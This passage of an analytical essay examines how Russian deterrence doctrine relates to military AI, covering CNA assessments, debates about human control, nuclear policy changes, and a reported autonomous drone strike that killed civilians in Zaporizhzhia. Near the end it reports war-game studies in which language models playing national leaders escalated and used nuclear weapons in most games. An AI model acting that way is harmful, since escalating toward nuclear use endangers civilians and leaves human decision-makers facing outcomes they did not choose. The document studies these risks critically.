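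Colonels Vokin and Makarov started from the limits of ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile flies to coordinates chosen beforehand, so it suits cities, bases and power stations but not a moving column of vehicles. Its predictable path also makes it easier to shoot down. A winged carrier guided by AI could dodge defences, search for a moving target and change its aim in flight. It might even deliver combat robots instead of a warhead. The colonels expected such weapons to be so effective that Russia would not need to use nuclear ones, and called them an "effective nuclear-free means of warning, preemption, deterrence and retaliation".

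No such weapon existed. The argument also fits badly with the theory of measured damage, because a missile that switched to a "better" target in flight could do more harm than Moscow intended. In another article in Massicot's review, Sterlin and his co-authors were less ambitious about conventional weapons in general. They considered nuclear weapons more cost-effective and wanted non-nuclear ones to complement them.

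Senior officers were mostly interested in speed and accuracy. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said that AI would make reconnaissance and targeting 2.5 times as efficient and double the accuracy of Russian strikes. In a 2019 Caspian Fleet drill, ships, aircraft and ground forces fed targets into one network, and commanders chose how to attack each one. The Russian press said the network had "AI elements". Edmonds and colleagues wrote in 2021 that human operators still ran this kind of system, but that the Defence Ministry expected later versions to find targets and assign missiles without operators.

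There is much less evidence that Russia wanted AI to measure the damage. McDonnell and colleagues found it unclear whether Russia planned to use AI to assess battle damage at all. They judged that Defence Ministry institutes were very likely interested in assessing the political and military effects of damage, but they cite CNA's own 2020 study of escalation management for this. The link between AI and measured damage is therefore mainly a Western inference, though a sensible one, since Russian theorists badly needed a tool for measuring damage.

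### Information operations

AI could in principle help with reflexive control by searching large amounts of data for what particular leaders fear and producing tailored messages. Russian officials connected AI with information conflict, but they talked mostly about what others might do to Russia. In 2019 Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of the Security Council, said that AI and other new technologies could do as much damage as weapons of mass destruction. An article in *Military Thought* described digital technologies and AI as "active tools for the de-sovereignization" of Russia, meaning that foreigners could use them to weaken the state's hold on its own society.

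*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett 2023) also reports that Defence Ministry officials saw AI as a powerful information tool against societies and political establishments. They expected it to affect the content, speed and volume of the information people receive. This is close to a general theory of AI propaganda, but it is not a plan for changing a particular government's decision in a crisis.

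The nearest thing to reflexive control in the CNA material is a 2018 article in the Russian navy's magazine, *Morskoi Sbornik*, which suggested using AI software to confuse an enemy's logistics with a false picture of supply hubs, warehouses and stock reports. This might lead enemy planners to send fuel to the wrong port, but it is a much smaller task than persuading a government to end a war.

Edmonds and colleagues noticed that Russians wrote a great deal about psychological warfare but much less about AI's part in it. They suggest that the subject may be too technical to describe simply, or the work may be secret. Secrecy is plausible, but if the work is secret, the published record cannot show whether Russia had adopted AI for reflexive control. Here too, analysts have mostly inferred the link from the doctrine.

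### What CNA thought Russia was already using

The US State Department's arms control bureau asked CNA to examine how AI might affect nuclear risks. CNA published the findings in April 2023, but McDonnell and colleagues did most of the research between October 2021 and February 2022, so the findings describe Russia just before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They rated their confidence on a scale borrowed from US intelligence agencies.

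| Possible Russian use | Status | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the military and political situation at the management centre | In use | Almost certain (95–99%) |
| Automating Strategic Rocket Forces systems, possibly including quick retargeting | In use | Almost certain |
| Guiding new nuclear and hypersonic weapons | In development | Almost certain |
| Combining sensor data for Perimeter's launch orders | In use | Very likely (80–95%) |
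| Adding AI to missile-warning radars | In development | Very likely |
| Finding fixed and mobile targets | In development | Likely (55–80%) |
| Assessing battle damage | Unclear | Not rated |

These ratings are less impressive than they look because the study counted almost any computer performing a task associated with intelligence as AI. The retargeting system, for example, stores several flight plans at each launcher. When an order arrives with a plan's number, the missile receives the new path within 10 to 15 seconds. This automation is useful but involves no learning. McDonnell and colleagues thought many Russian decision-support systems were similarly simple.

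At least five of the study's entries on the management centre also rely on the same Russian news report from January 2020 and on CNA's earlier work. "Almost certain" seems too strong for that evidence. According to the study's notes, the team found no evidence of AI in the centre's section for controlling the strategic nuclear forces.

McDonnell and colleagues expected Russia to use AI to gain decision time, analyse information for commanders, improve air and missile defence, and guide its strike weapons better. They reported that Russian military thinkers understood the gap between the hype and what existing systems could do, and worried that an enemy might attack through the AI or that design errors might damage Russia's own systems.

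The study discusses risks for all nuclear powers, but one example bears directly on the Russian escalation ladder. Software trained mostly on peacetime data might learn that a massive cyberattack warrants a nuclear response. In a war that had already killed thousands of people, the same cyberattack could be an attempt to de-escalate, because the enemy had chosen it over another missile strike. A leader who trusted the software could then escalate by mistake. AI could also reduce the danger if it gave leaders earlier and better warning. The team did not conclude which effect would be larger.

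### The human in the loop

Russian officials and officers disagreed about how long people would stay in charge of military AI. Yuri Borisov, a former deputy defence minister, insisted that machines made by humans would not work without humans. Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the head of the General Staff's academy, wrote in January 2021 that greater autonomy was inevitable. He expected soldiers to set tasks for robots instead of steering them. Edmonds and colleagues found no clear account of where human control would end in such a system.

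Some Defence Ministry researchers had a more technical reason for keeping a human commander. According to Bendett, they argued that a neural network learns only from expert knowledge and manuals, so it would miss the risky and inventive solutions that people find under stress. They wrote that a commander's lifetime of experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle". They were judging the narrow systems of the time, and their argument is a poor guide to later ones.

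In July 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Bendett wrote in May 2023 that the ministry had released only one official public document that touched on AI across the armed forces. He dates its release to March 2023, so he almost certainly means this concept. He says it enshrines human control over "many aspects" of military AI, which leaves room for exceptions.

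The concept was also a self-imposed rule. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats had endorsed the idea of meaningful human control but opposed any new binding limits, arguing that current law was enough and that such weapons did not yet exist.

The ministry opened its AI department in September 2022 to coordinate research and purchasing. Bendett found the ministry's stated position clear. AI would gather and process information, and the human commander would always make the final decision. He was less sure that this could continue as combat became faster. An officer with a few seconds to approve a machine's proposal still makes the final decision, but may not have time to find a reason to reject it.

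## What the war in Ukraine changed, 2022 to December 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the largest test so far of the theory of strategic deterrence. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, but some of its supporters did, and Moscow wanted to keep them out of the war. This was much like the regional wars Russian theorists had written about. The war also let Russian engineers try out AI in combat.

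### What the nuclear threats achieved

Three days into the invasion, Putin ordered his commanders to put the deterrent forces on "a special regime of combat readiness". Six months later, Russian diplomats said this had meant extra staff at the strategic forces' command centres.

In *The Future Russian Way of War* (Alberque and Golts, 2025), Alberque considers such threats very successful at keeping the United States and NATO out of direct combat, but less successful at stopping arms deliveries to Ukraine. Golts writes that the Kremlin announced a new "red line" whenever Western leaders discussed sending tanks, air defences or longer-range missiles, and hinted that crossing it might lead to nuclear use. Western governments consulted each other at length and then sent the weapons anyway, often too late for them to have the expected effect.

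The success Alberque describes in keeping NATO out of the war is hard to verify, because NATO had no obligation to defend Ukraine and might have stayed out anyway. Russia's failure to deter arms deliveries fits what Russian theorists had recognised around 2005, that few people believe a threat of nuclear war over something small.

Threats also worked against Russia. After its setbacks in the autumn of 2022, the Kremlin appeared to consider using a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. CIA director William Burns warned the head of Russian foreign intelligence about the consequences, and the Russian threats subsided for a few months.

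The Kremlin tried to make its threats more tangible. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals. In 2024 it held exercises with non-strategic nuclear forces near Ukraine. But Russia was already using the missiles and aircraft in these exercises to attack Ukraine with conventional weapons, so moving them frightened nobody. Taking real warheads out of storage would have alarmed the United States and risked a dangerous response. According to Golts, the organisers used mock-ups painted red instead.

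### The nuclear policies of 2020 and 2024

In June 2020 Putin signed the *Fundamentals of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence*, which listed the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. He replaced it with a new version on 19 November 2024. Both versions allow nuclear use in response to a nuclear attack, or to an attack on sites that the nuclear forces need to retaliate, but the new version changed other conditions.

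| Situation | 2020 policy | 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | Must threaten the very existence of the Russian state | Must create a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
| Warning of an attack through the air or space | Reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies | The same, or reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off en masse and crossed the Russian border |
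| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support | No specific rule | Counts as a joint attack by both |

The last row clearly refers to Ukraine and its Western suppliers. Golts says the revision significantly lowers the threshold for nuclear use. Alberque writes that the policy now covers any conditions Putin considers sufficient, which overstates the text, although a phrase like "critical threat" leaves Putin a lot of discretion. The published policy may also matter less than it seems. Golts points out that an actual decision to use nuclear weapons would follow top-secret procedures, and outsiders do not know whether Putin changed those.

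The passage on drones and mass air attack contains no number, so Russia can decide what counts as "en masse". Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without a nuclear response, so Moscow evidently does not treat such an attack as an automatic trigger. But the passage makes early warning harder, because drones and cruise missiles fly low, change course and are easy to confuse with decoys, whereas ballistic missiles follow fairly predictable paths. This gives Russia another reason to want AI in its radars, although the policy does not mention AI.

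### The Oreshnik and the call for more fear

Two days after Putin signed the new policy, Russia fired a medium-range missile called the Oreshnik at the Yuzhmash factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Its warheads carried no explosives. Putin said they fell at about 3 km per second, and that several of them together could do damage comparable to a nuclear explosion.

His claim is inconsistent with the physics. At 3,000 metres per second, each kilogram has ½ × 3,000² = 4.5 million joules of kinetic energy, and a kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules. A falling warhead therefore delivers roughly the energy of its own weight in TNT, while the Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tonnes.

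As a signal, the strike closely matched the lower part of the deterrence ladder. Russia fired one nuclear-capable missile without a nuclear warhead and publicized the strike. Golts thinks Russia was signaling mainly to Western governments and that the attempt failed. Those governments said the strike would not affect their support for Ukraine, and Ukraine kept firing Western long-range missiles into Russia. Russia still kept the Oreshnik in its plans, and President Alyaksandr Lukashenko of Belarus announced that Russia would deploy the missiles in his country by the end of 2025.

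Some Russian strategists wanted much harsher threats. In June 2023 Sergei Karaganov, a well-connected foreign-policy scholar, wrote that Russia should lower its nuclear threshold and be ready to strike targets in Europe if the West did not back down. A year later he published a book with Dmitri Trenin, another prominent analyst, and the retired admiral Sergei Avakyants. Its title, *От сдерживания к устрашению*, means "from *sderzhivanie* (holding adversaries back) to *ustrashenie* (frightening them)". The three men argued that Western leaders had lost their fear of nuclear war and that Russia had to restore it.

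At a forum in St Petersburg in June 2024, Karaganov asked Putin on stage about using nuclear weapons, and Putin answered that he saw no need to. The nuclear policy Putin signed that November moved partway towards Karaganov's position but kept *sderzhivanie* as its central term.

Trying to frighten its adversaries more might not have helped the Kremlin. If Adamsky is right that pressure provokes an adversary once it passes a culmination point, the Kremlin was already close to that point because it had announced so many red lines. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded on social media to Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand". Donald Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines closer to Russia.

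### Drones, data and command

Samuel Bendett's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) reviews Russian military AI two years into the war. It was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank separate from CNA. Bendett found that Russian thinking about AI resembled that of other major powers. The Defence Ministry was mainly interested in better drones, faster data analysis and advice for commanders. Its investments were shaped by what the United States and NATO were buying and by what Russian troops needed in Ukraine.

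On nuclear weapons, Bendett wrote only that Russia was "likely" to apply AI to the command and management of its nuclear forces. He warned that it was hard to tell whether the ministry had used AI in Ukraine, because Russia had published less about its military technology since the invasion.

In November 2026, Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister in charge of digital technology, described SVOD in an interview with the newspaper Kommersant. SVOD is a set of linked digital services that shows soldiers what is happening around them, including enemy aircraft, jamming and obstacles. Units in the same area can also use it to pass targets to each other. Russia began with a pilot in one of its six force groupings in 2025, and by September 2026 all six were using SVOD "to one extent or another", a phrase that could mean anything from a few headquarters to most of the front. Shcherbinin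 stressed that SVOD provides information and does not automate command.

Shcherbinin also told Kommersant that the ministry was introducing AI systems for analysing the battlefield, and that some were in combat trials. These systems combine data from sensors, satellites and open sources into a constantly updated model, in which AI identifies objects and works out how they are connected. They can then recommend targets and suggest a weapon based on its speed, range, accuracy and cost. He cited products from the American companies Palantir and Anduril as examples of the technology.

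Software like this could help Russia carry out limited strikes, but it would not settle how much damage would change a government's mind, the question Russian deterrence theorists had been stuck on. An officer needs to know speed, range, accuracy and cost to destroy a target, but none of these measures the effect on the enemy's leaders. The ministry may have other tools that it does not discuss with newspapers, but the one described here is an aid to ordinary fighting.

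The ministry also uses AI for office work. According to *AI, SVOD and Cybersecurity* (Khomyakov, 2026), more than 2,000 people in over 35 central military bodies can use a reference system built on a large language model. Another platform, whose AI agents draft regulations and make presentations, has more than 1,400 users.

Officials predict much bigger changes. Shcherbinin said that future wars would produce so much data on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the information sphere that armies could hardly process it without AI. The Defence Ministry released the remarks, and its television channel, Zvezda, carried them. In October 2026 Alexander Sidyakin, chair of the Russian parliament's committee on digital development, predicted that human involvement in the next war would be "minimal", The Moscow Times reported.

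### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had chosen the final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on their evidence. The drone that killed the civilians was a Molniya, flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Molniyas from the attacks on the city carried cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. On one of these computers, investigators found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. They said the computer's code showed which kinds of object it had learned to attack.

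They believe that an operator chooses a place, such as a petrol station, and sends the drone towards it, and that the drone picks out something to hit when it arrives, such as a propane tank. On most earlier drones with machine vision, the operator also picked the exact target, and the software only kept the drone locked on to it for the last part of the flight.

The evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the computers inside two other drones, but the New York Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Still, the lack of antennas is hard to explain if a human was steering. There is also an obvious military reason to build drones without a radio link, since the enemy could jam it.

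Ukraine has said Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine was running its own tests in occupied Crimea with AI that selects targets independently, and no deaths from those tests had been reported by August.

The computers were Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia but that buyers can find them on resale markets. Western export controls therefore make chips for small drones harder to get but do not keep them out of Russian weapons.

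The Kremlin wants to stop depending on foreign technology. Russia's first AI law took effect on 1 September 2026 and created a category of "sovereign" models that Russians must develop and control. A second category, "national" models, may contain foreign components or open-source software as long as the servers and data stay in Russia. The Moscow Times reported in late October that no model had yet officially received sovereign status.

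Anna Nadibaidze, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks talk of "killer robots" distracts from what matters about the Zaporizhzhia strike. Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) summarises her view that Russian developers obtain Western chips and chatbots despite sanctions, and that Russia trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat as a result. She also advises reading Russian military journals with caution, and the same caution applies to much of the evidence about AI and deterrence.

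### Could AI make misreading worse?

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, makes the most direct argument connecting Russian deterrence doctrine with AI. She begins with the difference between Western deterrence and *sderzhivanie*, which includes acting first to restrain an adversary. Russia's policy is also to keep the adversary guessing about the scale, time and place of a response, whereas Western governments generally prefer clear signals. Each side therefore already tends to misread the other.

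She then argues that software advising leaders in a crisis needs assumptions about what other countries' actions mean, and that its designers will probably take them from their own country's doctrine and data. In a crisis, each side's software will interpret the other's moves using assumptions the other side does not share.

In the last step, a leader with little time may accept the AI's interpretation and respond too strongly. AI works fast, often cannot explain its conclusions and may look more objective than a human adviser, especially when it confirms what the leader already believes. This could happen even if the software works as its designers intended. Zatsepina calls the result inadvertent escalation, because one side acted deliberately but did not mean its action to look as aggressive as it did to the other.

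In the earlier example of the dispute over the strait, Russia fires one conventional missile at a remote radar station as a warning. An American system trained on data from past air campaigns, which often opened with attacks on radars, reports that a major offensive has probably begun. The United States moves its bombers to safer airfields, and Russian software then reports that the bombers are preparing to attack.

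This could happen, but most of it could happen without AI. Human staff officers also learn their own country's doctrine and misjudge foreign ones. AI would make things worse only if it were harder to correct than those officers, or if leaders trusted it more.

AI might even reduce the problem, because a government could train software on Russian doctrine and ask it how Moscow would probably see a particular move. Zatsepina cites other scholars who expect AI to help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines, but answers that such benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. That objection is a good one for systems that rival governments would have to share, but weaker for a tool that one government builds to understand another, since it does not need the other's cooperation.

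Zatsepina writes that her analysis "does not make empirical claims about the operational integration of AI" into Russian nuclear decision-making. The most explicit Russian statement she quotes on AI and nuclear decisions seems to come from the same January 2021 article by the three colonels that CNA had relied on. She also includes "early escalation" in the Russian tradition, which Ven Bruusgaard would dispute.

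Zatsepina cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues as evidence of how AI behaves in a crisis. In the study, language models played national leaders in war games. The models tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. Zatsepina calls such experiments limited and stylised. One model played every country in each game, so the study was not designed to show whether different ideas of deterrence cause misreading.

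Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a later experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which three newer models played each other in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, which counts against any theory that measured threats make an adversary back down. But Payne's players were general-purpose language models, not Russian or American military systems built around rival doctrines, so Zatsepina's specific claim remains untested.

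CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) sorts the nuclear dangers of AI into three kinds. AI could affect nuclear command and control directly. It could change the nuclear balance, for example by making mobile missiles easier to find. Or AI in conventional forces could become entangled with nuclear risks, as when a targeting program recommends striking a command post without detecting that nuclear forces also use it. Each danger depends on the role left to humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure and whether it favours attack or defence. The AI that Russia acknowledges testing in combat belongs to its conventional forces, so the public evidence is most relevant to entanglement.

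### Battlefield need and imitation

A simpler explanation for Russian military AI is that Russia builds what its troops need and what its rivals already have. If deterrence doctrine were the main influence, Russian systems should differ noticeably from those of countries with other doctrines, but the visible ones do not differ much. Ukraine's Delta and the United States' Maven also help commanders make sense of battlefield data, and Ukraine is also testing drones that choose their own targets. Shcherbinin himself pointed to American companies to explain what the ministry was building.

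Putin's instructions fit this explanation. In December 2021, two months before the invasion, he called for AI to help commanders make decisions at every level, "especially at the tactical level". Zatsepina quotes this remark and describes a Russian urge to "catch up and overtake" that goes back to the Cold War arms race. This part of her article supports imitation as a motive at least as well as it supports doctrine. The two motives can coexist, since Russian officers in 2021 wanted AI partly because they feared an American strike on their nuclear forces.

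The comparison with Ukraine and the United States is limited to systems that Russia has chosen to reveal or that Ukraine has shot down. Battlefield software and drones are much easier to observe than anything inside a nuclear command post, so doctrine could matter more in nuclear command without any sign of it in the public evidence.

### Who decides on nuclear use

Russian officials and experts publicly agree that humans should keep full control over nuclear weapons. But they disagree about automating parts of early warning and nuclear command and control, according to a 2023 study by Oleg Shakirov that Zatsepina cites. A human could therefore make the final decision based on a warning that software had produced and assessed.

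In May 2024 a US State Department official said that the United States would never let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and urged Russia and China to declare the same. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Zatsepina thought a similar agreement with Russia was unlikely in the near term.

In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, summed up Moscow's position on military AI for the news site Lenta.ru. He said that using AI does not relieve the individual, the command or the state of responsibility under the laws of war. Lenta.ru also repeated a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States had effectively blocked a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in Geneva a month earlier and had got several provisions on human control removed from the text. Kozyulin's statement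 is compatible with Russia's reported actions in Geneva, because a state can hold a commander responsible for what a weapon does without requiring anyone to approve its choice of target.
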